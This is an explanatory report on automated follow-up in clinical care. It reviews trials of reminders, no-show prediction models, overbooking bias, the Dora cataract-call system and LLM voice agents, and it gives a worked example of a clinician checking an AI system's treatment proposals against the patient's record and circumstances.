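| Check | What can happen without it | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the patient already had the test or visit elsewhere? | An unnecessary repeat | Other hospitals' records, or the patient |
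| Has the patient died? | The family gets a reminder | Death registers and hospital records |
| Have the goals of care changed? | A patient who has chosen comfort care gets a call about a surveillance scan | Recent notes, referrals to palliative care |
| Are the phone number and address current? | Nobody gets the message, or a stranger does | The patient, at each visit; messages that bounce |
| Does the patient understand the language? | The patient can't act on the message | Language and interpreter fields |
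| Has the patient already confirmed or cancelled? | An irritating duplicate, or a reminder for a visit that no longer exists | Replies by text, app, phone and email |
| Does someone else manage the patient's appointments? | The message never reaches the person who arranges transport | Notes on care homes, carers and prisons |

Some of these facts are recorded in a field that software can read, if somebody has filled it in. A change in the goals of care is more likely to be written in a doctor's note, for example in a sentence saying that a woman with advanced heart failure wants no more hospital tests. An LLM can search for such sentences but will sometimes misread them. When a check suggests that a message is wrong, the software should hold the message, ask a person, and leave the follow-up open in the meantime. Otherwise a patient who still needs care would lose their follow-up because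 of a false match, like those GPT-4o made between scans.

Human callers run into the same problems. In the NHS pilot, patients who had already confirmed a visit in an app got annoyed when staff phoned about it. Staff didn't know whether the two-way text system was connected to the patient's notes. One caller reached a receptionist, looked up the organisation online and found it was a care home, and the caller wasn't allowed to speak to its residents. Some staff openly avoided patients who didn't speak English, and others seemed to skip names on the list that weren't obviously British.

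### When and how to remind

Text reminders make patients more likely to attend appointments. A Cochrane review described in *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) pooled seven randomised trials and found attendance about 14% higher, in relative terms, with a text than with no reminder.

Patients miss fewer visits when they get two reminders instead of one. *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* (2018) reports a trial that randomised 54,066 patients at 25 Kaiser Permanente Colorado primary care clinics to an automated text or call three days before the visit, one day before, or at both times. The share who missed the visit was 5.8% with the three-day reminder, 5.3% with the one-day reminder and 4.4% with both. Patients who got both were no less satisfied, although the survey reached only people who had kept their appointments. A reminder three days ahead should also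 give a clinic time to refill a cancelled slot, but the researchers didn't check whether clinics did so.

Wording may matter more than timing. Flagel describes a large randomised comparison in 14 Israeli hospitals, which sent nine versions of a text five days before the appointment. The share of patients who didn't turn up was 21.1% with the standard wording and 14.2% with the best alternative. That is a bigger improvement than in most of the phone-call trials below, and changing the wording adds nothing to the cost of sending a text.

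A reminder mainly helps people who already intend to come. *Harnessing conversational generative artificial intelligence and natural language processing* contrasts two trials from Catalonia's bowel screening programme, which asks people to return a stool sample. In one, texting people who had collected a kit but not sent it back within 14 days raised the return rate from 53.7% to 64.2%. In the other, texts replaced the introductory letter for everyone who hadn't responded. Participation didn't improve, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

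Patients miss appointments for many reasons. When Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, surveyed 186 patients who had missed one, the most common answer, given by only 22%, was that they hadn't known they had an appointment. A text reminder can't do much for someone who has no transport or can't take time off work. Patients sometimes give these reasons when they reply to a reminder, but according to Flagel, health systems discard almost all of this information.

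### Predicting who will miss an appointment

A no-show is an appointment that a patient misses without telling the clinic in time. The average no-show rate worldwide is about 23%, according to *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues). A no-show model is trained on past appointments and estimates the probability that a patient will miss a new one. Typical inputs are the patient's age, the distance to the clinic, how far ahead the clinic booked the appointment and, above all, how often the patient has missed appointments before.

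Such models are usually scored by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who missed an appointment than to one who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In the Kaiser trial, the model scored 0.93, and a version that used only the number of recently missed visits scored 0.92. But the task was easier because the researchers scored the model on the patients they had built it from and left out cancelled visits.

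Independent tests tend to produce worse results. More than 142 health care organisations use a no-show model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records. Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, tested its first version on 92,457 primary care patients in Texas, and it scored 0.58. Its high risk estimates were also too high, and its low ones too low. The researchers still found it modestly useful for a clinic that phones everyone above a risk cut-off between 20% and 30%, but this benefit disappeared when they used the newer version's definition of a no-show.

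Models also become less accurate over time. McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, built a model for MRI appointments at the University Hospital of Zurich from records for 2015 to 2021. Its score fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in a silent trial that began in 2022. One of its strongest warning signs was an appointment with no recorded reason. These made up around 14% of appointments for most of the training period, but only 5–6% by the time staff started making calls.

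A clinic can use no-show predictions to give the patients at highest risk extra help to attend, or it can assume that they won't come and book someone else into the slot. The same error in the model has opposite effects in these two uses. In Texas, the model predicted only 86% as many no-shows among Black patients as occurred, so a clinic that used it to decide whom to phone would have called too few of them. If the clinic had used it for overbooking, the error would have protected them a little from being double-booked.

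### Extra help for patients at high risk

Four trials give a sense of what extra contact achieves. In each, software identified patients at high risk of missing an appointment, and some of them got the extra contact. Flagel lists the first two in the table. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients* (Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, and McMahon and colleagues report the fourth.

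| Trial | Extra contact | Missed with it | Missed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American academic primary care | Phone call | 22.8% | 29.2% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | Call from a scheduler | 33% | 36% |
| Penn Medicine, Philadelphia | Automated call on top of texts | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| University Hospital of Zurich | Phone call before an MRI scan | 21.9% | 22.0% |

MetroHealth is a safety-net health system, meaning it treats many poor or uninsured patients. In 2022, its schedulers phoned a random selection of internal medicine patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023), the schedulers offered transport or a remote appointment to patients who mentioned an obstacle. Among Black patients, 36% of those in the group that got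 calls missed their appointment, compared with 42% in the group that didn't. The calls prevented one missed visit for about every 17 Black patients assigned to a call, compared with one for about every 33 patients overall. The researchers think the effect was larger among Black patients partly because minority patients were more likely to answer the phone.

Case Western Reserve University describes the result for Black patients as a 36% reduction in no-shows, but in Flagel's table the rate fell from 42% to 36%, a reduction of 6 percentage points, or about 14%. Perhaps someone mistook the final no-show rate for the size of the reduction.

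The Penn trial was much larger, with 59,994 patients over four weeks. The automated call let people confirm, cancel or reschedule. The share of appointments completed rose from 75.9% to 77.8%, or about one extra visit for every 53 patients, with the largest increase among Black patients. The effect is small, but automated calls cost very little, and the gain persisted over six months in more than 244,000 further patients.

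Completed appointments are a better measure for follow-up than no-show rates. Oikonomidi and colleagues reviewed three trials of targeted phone calls in which the typical no-show rate fell by about 39%. In one trial, with 3,851 appointments, the calls probably didn't raise attendance. Patients who would have missed the visit may have cancelled or moved it, which frees a slot for someone else but doesn't get the first patient seen.

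The Zurich trial found no clear benefit from the calls, but it was too small to rule one out. With 274 patients in one group and 460 in the other, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 6 percentage points in no-shows to a rise of about 6. The researchers had planned for one fewer no-show a week among roughly ten calls, and no trial in the table found an effect that large. The control group was also only partly random, because every high-risk patient went into it on days without calls.

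The scheduler in Zurich reached only 58% of the patients and didn't systematically try the others again. Those who answered missed 18.4% of their appointments, and those who didn't answer missed 26.7%. People who pick up the phone are probably better at keeping appointments anyway, which could explain the difference. If the calls had helped much, the whole group should have done better than the control group.

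Calls also depend on the staff who make them. In the NHS pilot, nine outpatient services volunteered to phone patients whom an American model had marked as at high risk of missing their appointments. Each called between 3% and 39% of eligible patients. No-shows fell significantly in three services, all of which were trying other remedies at the same time. In the best of the three, the no-show rate fell from 10.0% to 7.2% while staff called 39% of patients, then rose to 10.3% in the second phase, when they called 8%. The script asked staff to offer help with transport or interpreting, but most didn't use it, and some calls lasted only 20 seconds. One staff member told the researchers that they hadn't signed up to work in a call centre.

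None of these trials shows how much the prediction itself contributes. As Flagel points out, no study has compared targeted reminders with reminders for everyone. In the Kaiser trial, which comes closest, the second reminder prevented one missed visit for every 25 patients in the highest-risk quarter and one for every 1,328 among the rest. Automated texts are cheap enough that a clinic may as well send the second one to everybody, but for calls by staff the choice of patients matters a great deal. Past no-shows predicted new ones so well in that trial that a clinic might get most of the benefit from a simple list of patients who missed a visit in the past six months.

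Flagel also distinguishes between who is likely to miss an appointment and whose behaviour a call would change. Someone who has missed ten visits may miss the eleventh even after a call. A programme for mothers in India could make only a limited number of health worker calls, so it used software to direct them to the women most likely to respond, based on past calls. In a field study of 23,003 women, about 30% fewer stopped listening to automated voice messages than in the control group. This result is only weak evidence about attendance at appointments.

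### Overbooking and who ends up waiting

Suppose a clinic books two patients into one slot, and each has a 40% chance of missing it. If their decisions are independent, the possibilities are as follows.

| | Second patient comes (60%) | Second patient misses (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| First patient comes (60%) | 36% | 24% |
| First patient misses (40%) | 24% | 16% |

In a double-booked slot, both patients come 36% of the time, exactly one comes 48% of the time, and neither comes 16% of the time. With only one patient booked, the doctor would be idle in 40% of slots, so double-booking cuts idle time by more than half, but about one slot in three has one patient too many. These figures also assume that one patient's attendance is independent of the other's, which is optimistic. A snowstorm that keeps one patient at home probably keeps both there, and on a fine day the clinic gets more clashes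 than calculated.

Two reliable patients, each with a 10% chance of missing the slot, would clash 81% of the time. Scheduling software designed to avoid clashes therefore double-books the patients with the highest predicted risk of not turning up. If staff see the two high-risk patients in random order, each one who comes has a 30% chance of having to wait for the other. The delay also affects whoever has the next slot.

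*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examined how appointment scheduling affects patients when one racial group has a higher no-show rate. A typical scheduling program minimises a combined measure of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime. At the large specialty clinic whose data the study used, Black patients were more likely to miss appointments, so the program disproportionately gave them overbooked slots or the slots right after those. As a result, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

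This can happen even if the program has no data on race, because past no-shows can carry much of the same information. In INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), Harris gives transport as an example of an obstacle that patients can't control but that the schedule penalises them for. The press release also suggests that Black patients can wait 30% longer at doctors' offices in general, but data from one clinic can't show that.

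The remedy was to have the program minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. For example, in an invented clinic, a third of the patients are Black. Under schedule A, Black patients wait 13 minutes on average and the others 10, so the overall average is 11. Under schedule B, both groups wait 11.2 minutes. If the doctor's time costs the same either way, the usual program picks A because its overall average is lower. The race-aware program picks B because the longest group average is 11.2 minutes under B, compared with 13 under A.

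On the clinic's data, the race-aware program removed the gap at a similar total cost. Samorani and colleagues also tried methods that ignore race, but none was both fair and efficient. The race-aware program requires clinics to record patients' race and schedule by it. Some clinics will find that awkward, and they would probably have to explain it to patients and a lawyer.

Flagel describes an American academic health system that declined, on equity grounds, to overbook according to each patient's risk of a no-show. The inputs to its supplier's model included ethnicity, religion and financial class. The health system used the predictions for outreach instead, and no-shows fell by an average of 9% in relative terms across 12 clinics, though there was no control group. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* describes prediction software that still offers the other approach, double-booking on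 purpose to limit a clinic's losses.

For follow-up care, the case for extra help is stronger than the case for overbooking. Oikonomidi and colleagues rate the effect of overbooking on no-shows as uncertain, and a double-booked slot seems unlikely to help anyone attend. It may even discourage attendance, because a patient who waits an hour has a reason not to come next time. Another missed visit would raise that patient's predicted risk and make another overbooked slot more likely. This cycle is plausible, but these studies didn't measure it.

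### Calls that decide who is seen again

Some follow-up calls replace a consultation. Dora, a voice AI from the British company Ufonia, phones people after routine cataract surgery, in which a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens. It asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of vision). According to *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, the version that the NHS uses follows fixed rules during the conversation, and a fixed algorithm then turns the answers into a "pass" or "fail" for a clinician to review.

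In an early British study, ophthalmologists supervised Dora's calls and made their own decisions about which patients to review. *Safety and efficacy of an automated telephone call* reports that Dora flagged 94% of the patients they wanted to review (its sensitivity, or recall) and cleared 86% of those they didn't (its specificity). No patient came back unplanned within two weeks with a problem that unexpectedly changed their treatment.

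That study compared Dora with a specialist on the same call, so it did not show whether the call finds what ordinary care would find. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 105 patients in Maastricht. Some of its authors work for Ufonia. Each patient got a call from a Dutch version of Dora one week and four weeks after surgery, as well as the usual care. Usual care was normally a phone call from a clinician at one week and a hospital examination at four weeks.

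At one week, Dora flagged 51 of the 87 patients whom a clinician also called. The clinicians had concerns about one patient, whom Dora had also flagged. Dora's sensitivity was therefore 100%, but this is based on a single case, and the true value could be as low as 21%. Its specificity was 42%. A clinic that relied on Dora would have avoided 36 of the 87 clinician calls but still had to review the other 51 patients.

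Mishearing isn't the main cause of the false alarms. Other clinicians listened to recordings of Dora's 100 calls at one week without knowing its decisions, and the published percentages imply that they wanted to review 44 of the patients themselves. A clinician on the phone can ask what the redness looks like and decide that it is harmless, but someone who hears only the answers to Dora's questions can't ask for more detail and so has to be cautious.

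Dora misheard some patients, and its safeguard of repeating a question when it missed the answer made matters worse. Two patients said they had new floaters, but the software didn't catch it and asked again. Both then said no, and Dora recorded that they had no floaters, although people listening to the recording could hear the first answer. These were two of only six patients who had new floaters at one week.

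At four weeks, Dora cleared four patients (4.1%) who needed a change in their care. Three had no symptoms, but an eye doctor using a slit lamp, a microscope for examining the eye, found inflammatory cells in all three. One of them also had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye. All three needed steroid treatment and more visits. The fourth had double vision caused by an earlier operation on the other eye. A human caller would probably have missed the first three too, since they had no symptoms to report. Wanten and colleagues conclude that Dora can replace a clinician's phone call in routine cases but can't fully replace an examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a later review, also argues that the British results don't justify replacing all visits.

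The Dutch study excluded people who didn't speak Dutch, had serious hearing or cognitive problems, or had had complicated surgery. Those patients still need another form of follow-up, as do patients who don't answer the call. An unanswered call is no evidence that the eye is healing, so the follow-up should stay open until a clinician has reached the patient.

### Texts after discharge and agents that talk freely

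Hospitals also use automated messages to check on patients who have just gone home. At the University of Pennsylvania, Bressman, Long and colleagues assessed a texting programme intended to reduce the use of acute care after discharge (*Evaluation of an Automated Text Message–Based Program*, 2022). Profka, Wang and colleagues grouped patients by how they interacted with such texts and looked at their use of acute care (*Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program*, 2025).

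Comparing patients who reply with those who don't is a poor way to judge whether the texts work, for the same reason as in Zurich. Patients who are too ill to answer a text are also more likely to return to hospital, so those who reply would do better even if the messages had no effect. A fair test assigns patients at random to receive texts or not, and counts everyone in the texting group, including those who never answer. A missing reply may still be a useful warning if a nurse has time to phone the patient.

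Generative voice agents can do more than Dora. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, define them as conversational systems that run on LLMs and can understand and produce natural speech in real time. They expect these agents to extend the reach of clinical teams if developers validate them rigorously. If a patient says "it's been a bit sore since I went back to the allotment", the agent could ask a sensible next question, whereas an older system might ask the patient to rephrase.

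Agents that compose their sentences as they go are harder to test. The Dutch version of Dora can say only a limited number of sentences, so the researchers could check every translation before the first call. Nobody can check everything a freely composing agent might say, so a hospital has to sample conversations instead, and the sample may not include rare but dangerous advice.

There is much less trial evidence on LLM follow-up than on reminders. *Application of Narrative and AI-Assisted Follow-Up After Voluntary Medical Male Circumcision* reports a randomised trial in which patients rated LLM-assisted follow-up and the alternative about equally, at "satisfied" on average. Ratings of the LLM version varied more, so some patients were unhappy with it. The researchers suggest that others may have liked it because they found it less embarrassing to describe their symptoms to a machine. Satisfaction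 ratings don't show whether the system would catch an infection.

The next version of Dora will combine the two approaches in a planned trial in several languages. An LLM will hold the conversation, while the fixed algorithm will still decide between pass and fail and clinicians will oversee the result. MedDEx and the NHS colonoscopy system divide the work similarly, and here too the fixed rules can't correct an answer that the LLM has misunderstood.

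## How to check a proposal against the patient

A system that proposes a pathway, a date or a phone call works from facts about one patient. It may have misread some of those facts, and others may never have reached it. A clinician therefore has to compare the proposal with the guideline, the record and the patient. The full check has eight steps:

1. Write down a plan before reading the proposal, if the stakes justify it.
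2. Confirm that the patient belongs to the group the pathway covers.
3. Trace each decisive fact to its source.
4. Confirm the guideline, country and version.
5. Look for steps that are missing or in the wrong order.
6. Ask what the system could not see.
7. Weigh the patient's other illnesses, frailty and wishes.
8. Decide, and record the reason.

Separate studies support most of these steps, but none of them tested the list as a whole.

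### One patient, five guidelines

Checking is hardest when a patient has several diseases, because guidelines that are sensible individually can be unreasonable in combination. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) applied every relevant guideline to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis (fragile bones) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. Even though the researchers tried to pick the simplest and cheapest option where the guidelines left a choice, she would take 12 drugs, in 19 doses at five times of day, costing $406 a month. She would also have 14 other tasks, such as protecting her joints and exercising on most days.

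Some of the advice conflicts. Her arthritis drug, naproxen, can raise her blood pressure, and it makes bleeding more likely when combined with the aspirin she takes because of her diabetes. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline advises against it for some people with advanced nerve damage in their feet. None of the nine guidelines that Boyd and colleagues reviewed discussed the burden of the whole treatment on the patient.

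Doctors would prescribe a different regimen today. According to *Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, several guidelines now cover patients with multiple diseases, but most still address one disease at a time. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015), in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*, examined 12 British national guidelines. In the one for type 2 diabetes, they found 32 potentially serious interactions between a recommended drug and another disease, 27 of them with chronic kidney disease. Software that ran a separate pathway for each diagnosis would add up the recommendations much as Boyd and colleagues did.

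In an invented example, a woman of 79 with the same five diseases sees her doctor in November 2026 about painful knees. Her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, has risen from 7.2% to 8.4%. An AI system reads her record and proposes:

- naproxen twice a day for her knees
- a higher dose of gliclazide, a drug that lowers blood sugar
- another HbA1c test in three months
- a weight-bearing exercise class for her bones
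- a kidney blood test in March 2027, a year after the last one
- no further follow-up at the lung clinic, because the record shows no flare-ups in the past year.

### How much checking a proposal needs

The full check could easily take up a whole consultation, so no clinic can apply it to every text message. The right amount of checking depends on how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether anyone would notice it in time.

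| Proposal | Harm if it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder for a booked blood test | A wasted trip | Yes | Yes, the patient would ring | Brief |
| HbA1c test in three months instead of six | An unnecessary test | Yes | Probably, when the result arrives | Brief |
| Naproxen for a 79-year-old | Bleeding or kidney damage | Not always | Perhaps too late | Full |
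| Colonoscopy in three years instead of three months | A cancer may grow | Not always | Probably not for years | Full |
| No follow-up | A disease may progress | Not always | Probably not | Full |

For a brief check, the clinician confirms that the record belongs to this patient, looks up the one result the proposal depends on, and asks whether anything has changed since. If any answer is doubtful, the clinician does the full check.

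"No follow-up" needs special care because nothing later prompts a review. A patient given the wrong date still comes back, and someone can correct the plan then. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Doing nothing risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. The 37% figure would presumably be lower for routine patients, since a doctor had found each of these cases difficult enough to ask about.

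A hospital may produce too many of these proposals to check each one with all eight steps. In the British colonoscopy tests, at least half the patients needed no follow-up. A clinician can save time by listing the findings that would make follow-up necessary and checking for those. After a colonoscopy, the list would include a poorly cleaned bowel, a missing pathology result, an inherited cancer syndrome and inflammatory bowel disease. Telling the patient which symptoms should bring them back also helps.

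### A plan before the proposal

A doctor who writes a plan before reading the proposal has something to compare it with. Without a plan, the doctor can easily judge the items on the screen and never think of one that is missing. (The next section covers the evidence that reviewers miss errors.) One or two lines are enough. For the woman with painful knees, the doctor writes, "Sugar up: find out why before changing drugs. Knees: try a gel. Check kidneys."

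Two independent plans are useful because people and models tend to make different mistakes. In an experiment with 101 generalist doctors, Wu and colleagues calculated that adding all the model's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced plans that scored higher than either the doctors' or the model's alone. But adding everything is a poor rule for a patient who already takes 12 drugs, so it is better to treat a difference between the plans as a reason to check the facts again.

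### The group, the facts and the guideline

Every pathway has entry criteria, and a system can follow the steps correctly for someone who should not have been on it, as with a quarter of the patients in the London colonoscopy audit. The clinician should check the pathway's exclusions as well as the diagnosis. In the example, the clinic's pathway for knee pain excludes people with poor kidney function. The system put the woman on it because her last kidney test at the clinic, in March, was satisfactory.

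The next step is to find the facts that would change the proposal if they were wrong. Her kidney function is one of them, though her height probably isn't. The doctor opens the original results and finds a letter from a hospital that treated the woman after a fall in September. It gives her kidney function as 38, on a scale where doctors suspect chronic kidney disease if the figure stays below 60 for three months. A single result doesn't prove she has the disease, but it is a good reason not to start naproxen before repeating the test.

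This search is still necessary when a proposal comes with a well-written explanation. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) asked four LLMs to recommend treatment for patients with cancers of the liver, bile ducts or pancreas. In the cases the researchers reviewed in detail, the explanations were fluent whether or not the recommendation was right. The researchers advise checking each stated premise against the source reports.

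The patient record behind a proposal can also be wrong. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* cites studies in which actors visited doctors as patients, and nearly a third of the physical examination steps recorded in the doctors' notes had not taken place. The woman's record contains the entry "feet normal", but a podiatrist's letter describes numbness in both. The doctor can find out which is right by examining her feet.

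The clinician also needs to know which guideline the system used, because a recommendation can be correct in one country and wrong in another, as with the thyroid and colonoscopy intervals. Guidelines for the same disease can also differ. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) had to accept a range of protein targets for people with kidney disease because two major guidelines disagree. For someone who weighs 60 kilograms, the range is 33 to 48 grams a day.

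The guideline's version is just as important. If the proposal doesn't name its guideline and year, asking the model to recall them is risky, since even GPT-5 gave the correct title less than a third of the time in CPGBench. The hospital's own copy may also be out of date. *Clinicians' and Patients' Experiences and Perceptions*, a review on infections after surgery, found that some staff knowingly didn't follow hospital guidelines because they considered them outdated or too vague.

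### Missing steps and missing circumstances

Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM, and many of them concerned counselling and follow-up. That share may be too high, because the automatic marker was strict and often counted a step as missing when it was only implied in the model's answer. The finding still suggests that clinicians should start from the guideline and look for each of its steps in the proposal. A clinician who starts from the proposal will check the steps it includes but can overlook those it omits.

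In the example, the proposal schedules a kidney test for March, four months after the woman would start a drug that can damage her kidneys. The test should come before she starts the drug. The proposal also leaves out a review of metformin, another of her diabetes drugs, whose dose doctors may need to lower when the kidneys work less well.

Other important facts, such as a patient's circumstances at home, may not be in any document. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) analysed 4,496 recordings that patients had made of their visits to American clinics. When there was a sign of trouble, such as a missed appointment or a worse test result, clinicians asked about it in 55% of cases. Four to six months later, the problem had improved in 73% of cases where the care plan took account of the patient's circumstances,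 compared with 46% where it didn't. The researchers didn't assign care plans at random, and some circumstances are easier to deal with than others, so the plans may explain only part of the difference.

Clinicians can easily copy this method by asking the patient what caused the problem that prompted the proposal. One diabetic patient in the programme explained that their medicines had twice been stolen from the entrance to the apartment. The clinician had the medicines sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead, and the patient's HbA1c fell from 9.1% to 7.4%.

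When the doctor in the example asks the woman about her blood sugar, she says that her husband used to sort her tablets into a box. He died in August, and she has missed many doses since. If her dose of gliclazide were raised and she then started taking it regularly, her blood sugar could fall dangerously low. She also says that an out-of-hours clinic has treated her twice this year for bad spells of breathlessness. Those flare-ups are missing from her record, so the reason for ending her lung follow-up was false.

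### When the recommendations conflict

Even recent models have trouble when the guidelines for a patient's diseases conflict. Göz and colleagues tested nine models in October 2026 on 76 invented patients who needed dietary advice, many of them with diseases whose guidelines disagree. The five commercial models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, covered 81% to 92% of what a dietitian-approved checklist required, but fully resolved only 57% to 89% of the conflicts. Partial answers earned no credit on the conflicts, which explains some of the gap. Other LLMs did most of the marking, but a dietitian who marked a sample without seeing their verdicts agreed with them on 90% of items.

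To resolve such conflicts, a clinician can ask what each recommendation would do for this patient, how soon, what it could make worse, and how much work it would involve. Counting the recommendations won't resolve them. Timing is particularly important for frail people, who may not live long enough to benefit from a treatment that takes ten years to prevent a complication. Of the guidelines Boyd and colleagues reviewed, only the one for diabetes compared the time a treatment needs with the patient's life expectancy. It suggested that looser control of blood sugar may suit some older people.

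Patients also differ in how much work they can manage. *Factors Associated with Treatment Burden in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* notes that two people with similar diseases and treatments can find them very different to live with. The woman's doctor therefore asks what she most wants from her care. She wants to keep living in her flat and is afraid of falling again, which makes low blood sugar a greater worry than a slightly high HbA1c.

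Doctors should distinguish a patient's preferences from obstacles to care. *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study with medical specialists, found that many of them struggled to do this. If the woman refuses the exercise class because she dislikes groups, the doctor should respect that and offer something else. If she refuses because no bus goes there, recording her refusal as a preference would deny her care that she wants.

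### Decide and record the reason

The doctor can now take each proposal in turn.

| Proposal | What the check found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Naproxen | Poor kidney function in a hospital letter; she takes aspirin too | Reject; try a painkilling gel |
| Higher dose of gliclazide | Missed tablets since her husband died | Reject; the pharmacy will supply a weekly pill box |
| HbA1c test in three months | Nothing against it | Accept |
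| Weight-bearing exercise class | Numb feet and a recent fall | Change; a physiotherapist will choose safe exercises |
| Kidney test in March | Needed now | Change; test this week, then review metformin |
| No lung follow-up | Two flare-ups missing from the record | Reject; keep the next appointment |

A useful record gives the fact behind the decision, its source and what will happen instead, for example: "Naproxen rejected. Kidney function 38 in September, see hospital letter. Gel instead, repeat test by 20 November." A colleague can check this and reconsider the decision if the next test is normal, which would not be possible with a note that read only "Not appropriate". The date for the repeat test is also essential, because a doctor who rejects a proposal without replacing it is in effect choosing no follow-up.

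### Good and bad reasons to depart from a pathway

All the departures in the example follow from facts about the woman. A departure is also sound when a patient understands the recommendation and refuses it, or when the treatment is unavailable. Habit and convenience are poor reasons for departing, although doctors seldom cite them.

*Management of chronic spontaneous urticaria* reports a worldwide survey of 339 doctors on why they didn't follow, or departed from, the guidelines for a form of long-lasting hives. The most common reason, given by 43.9%, was that they relied more on their own experience. Another 29.8% found the recommended approach too simple for the disease. In Latin America, the most common reason was that some recommendations couldn't be carried out in the doctor's country. *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* surveyed general practitioners about 16 recommendations.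 On average, they cited a poor fit with the patient as a barrier 25.2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for habit or lack of motivation. Both surveys rely on doctors' own accounts, and a poor fit with the patient is a more respectable reason to give than habit.

One test of a reason for overriding a proposal is whether it would apply equally to the next patient. Poor kidney function is a reason not to give this woman naproxen. "I don't believe in three-month blood tests" applies to everyone, so it is a disagreement with the guideline. The objection may be well founded, but the doctor should take it to the people who maintain the pathway instead of settling it alone, one patient at a time. Another test is whether a colleague could verify the reason.

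Written reasons for not following a standard seem fairly trustworthy. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* summarises a study in which colleagues reviewed the medical reasons doctors had recorded for not following a quality standard. Most were correct, but the review also revealed some misconceptions. The researchers warned that the results might differ where doctors have money at stake. It makes sense to count such exceptions separately, as *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool* did in a trial with child health professionals. Once the researchers allowed for valid reasons, adherence was high with and without the tool.

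The standard pathway is still the right starting point for most patients. A guideline can draw on far more cases than any doctor will treat, and doctors remember a patient who did badly on the standard plan more easily than the many who did well. Small departures also add up, as in the European screening programmes where doctors called nearly all low-risk patients back too early. Making the standard pathway the default means that anyone who departs from it has to give a reason that someone else can examine.

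This argument gets weaker the more diseases a patient has, because the trials behind a guideline often excluded people with several diseases. Boyd and colleagues also warned against paying doctors according to how closely they follow single-disease guidelines. Doctors could lose income for adapting care to a complicated patient, and some might avoid such patients.

### What asking the model again can reveal

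A clinician who doubts an LLM's proposal can ask again. Landon, Savage and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (2025). They wrote four short cases about hospital patients, each with a yes-or-no decision on which doctors disagree. In spring 2025, they gave each case to six LLMs five times, using a fresh session each time.

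| Decision | Models mostly for | Models mostly against | Least consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuse blood at a borderline level | 4 | 2 | Same answer in 3 of 5 runs |
| Restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer | 3 | 3 | Same answer in 3 of 5 runs |
| Send a patient home despite a slightly worse kidney test | 3 | 3 | Same answer in 4 of 5 runs |
| Give a substitute blood thinner around a procedure | 1 | 5 | Same answer in 3 of 5 runs |

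The models' answers conflicted in every case, and five of the six models contradicted their own answers at least once. The sixth, OpenEvidence, is built on medical literature and gave short, confident answers. No answer mentioned that the decision was inherently uncertain. The researchers had chosen cases without a single right answer, so the results don't measure how often the models were wrong. But a doctor who asked only once could get a firm "yes" when a second attempt would have produced a "no". In a post for Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, the researchers advise clinicians to ask again or try more than one model.

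The problem has persisted in newer models. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Jo and colleagues gave each of four models the same 107 real cancer cases four times. The recommended treatment differed from the model's first answer in 12.8% of the repeats with Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% with GPT-5.2 and 28.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If the answers vary, the decision is probably close or the model lacks a fact it needs. The reasons given for each answer can show the clinician what to look up, and the most useful reason may come from the minority answer. In the case about the substitute blood thinner, only Grok 3 recommended the substitute, and only its answer mentioned that the patient differed from those in the main trial, which a doctor could want to know even if they disagreed with the recommendation.

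The clinician learns less when repeated answers agree than when they differ. Suppose a model would give one answer 80% of the time and the opposite answer 20%. Two runs would agree 68% of the time, so a clinician who asked twice would usually miss the uncertainty. Five runs would all agree only 33% of the time.

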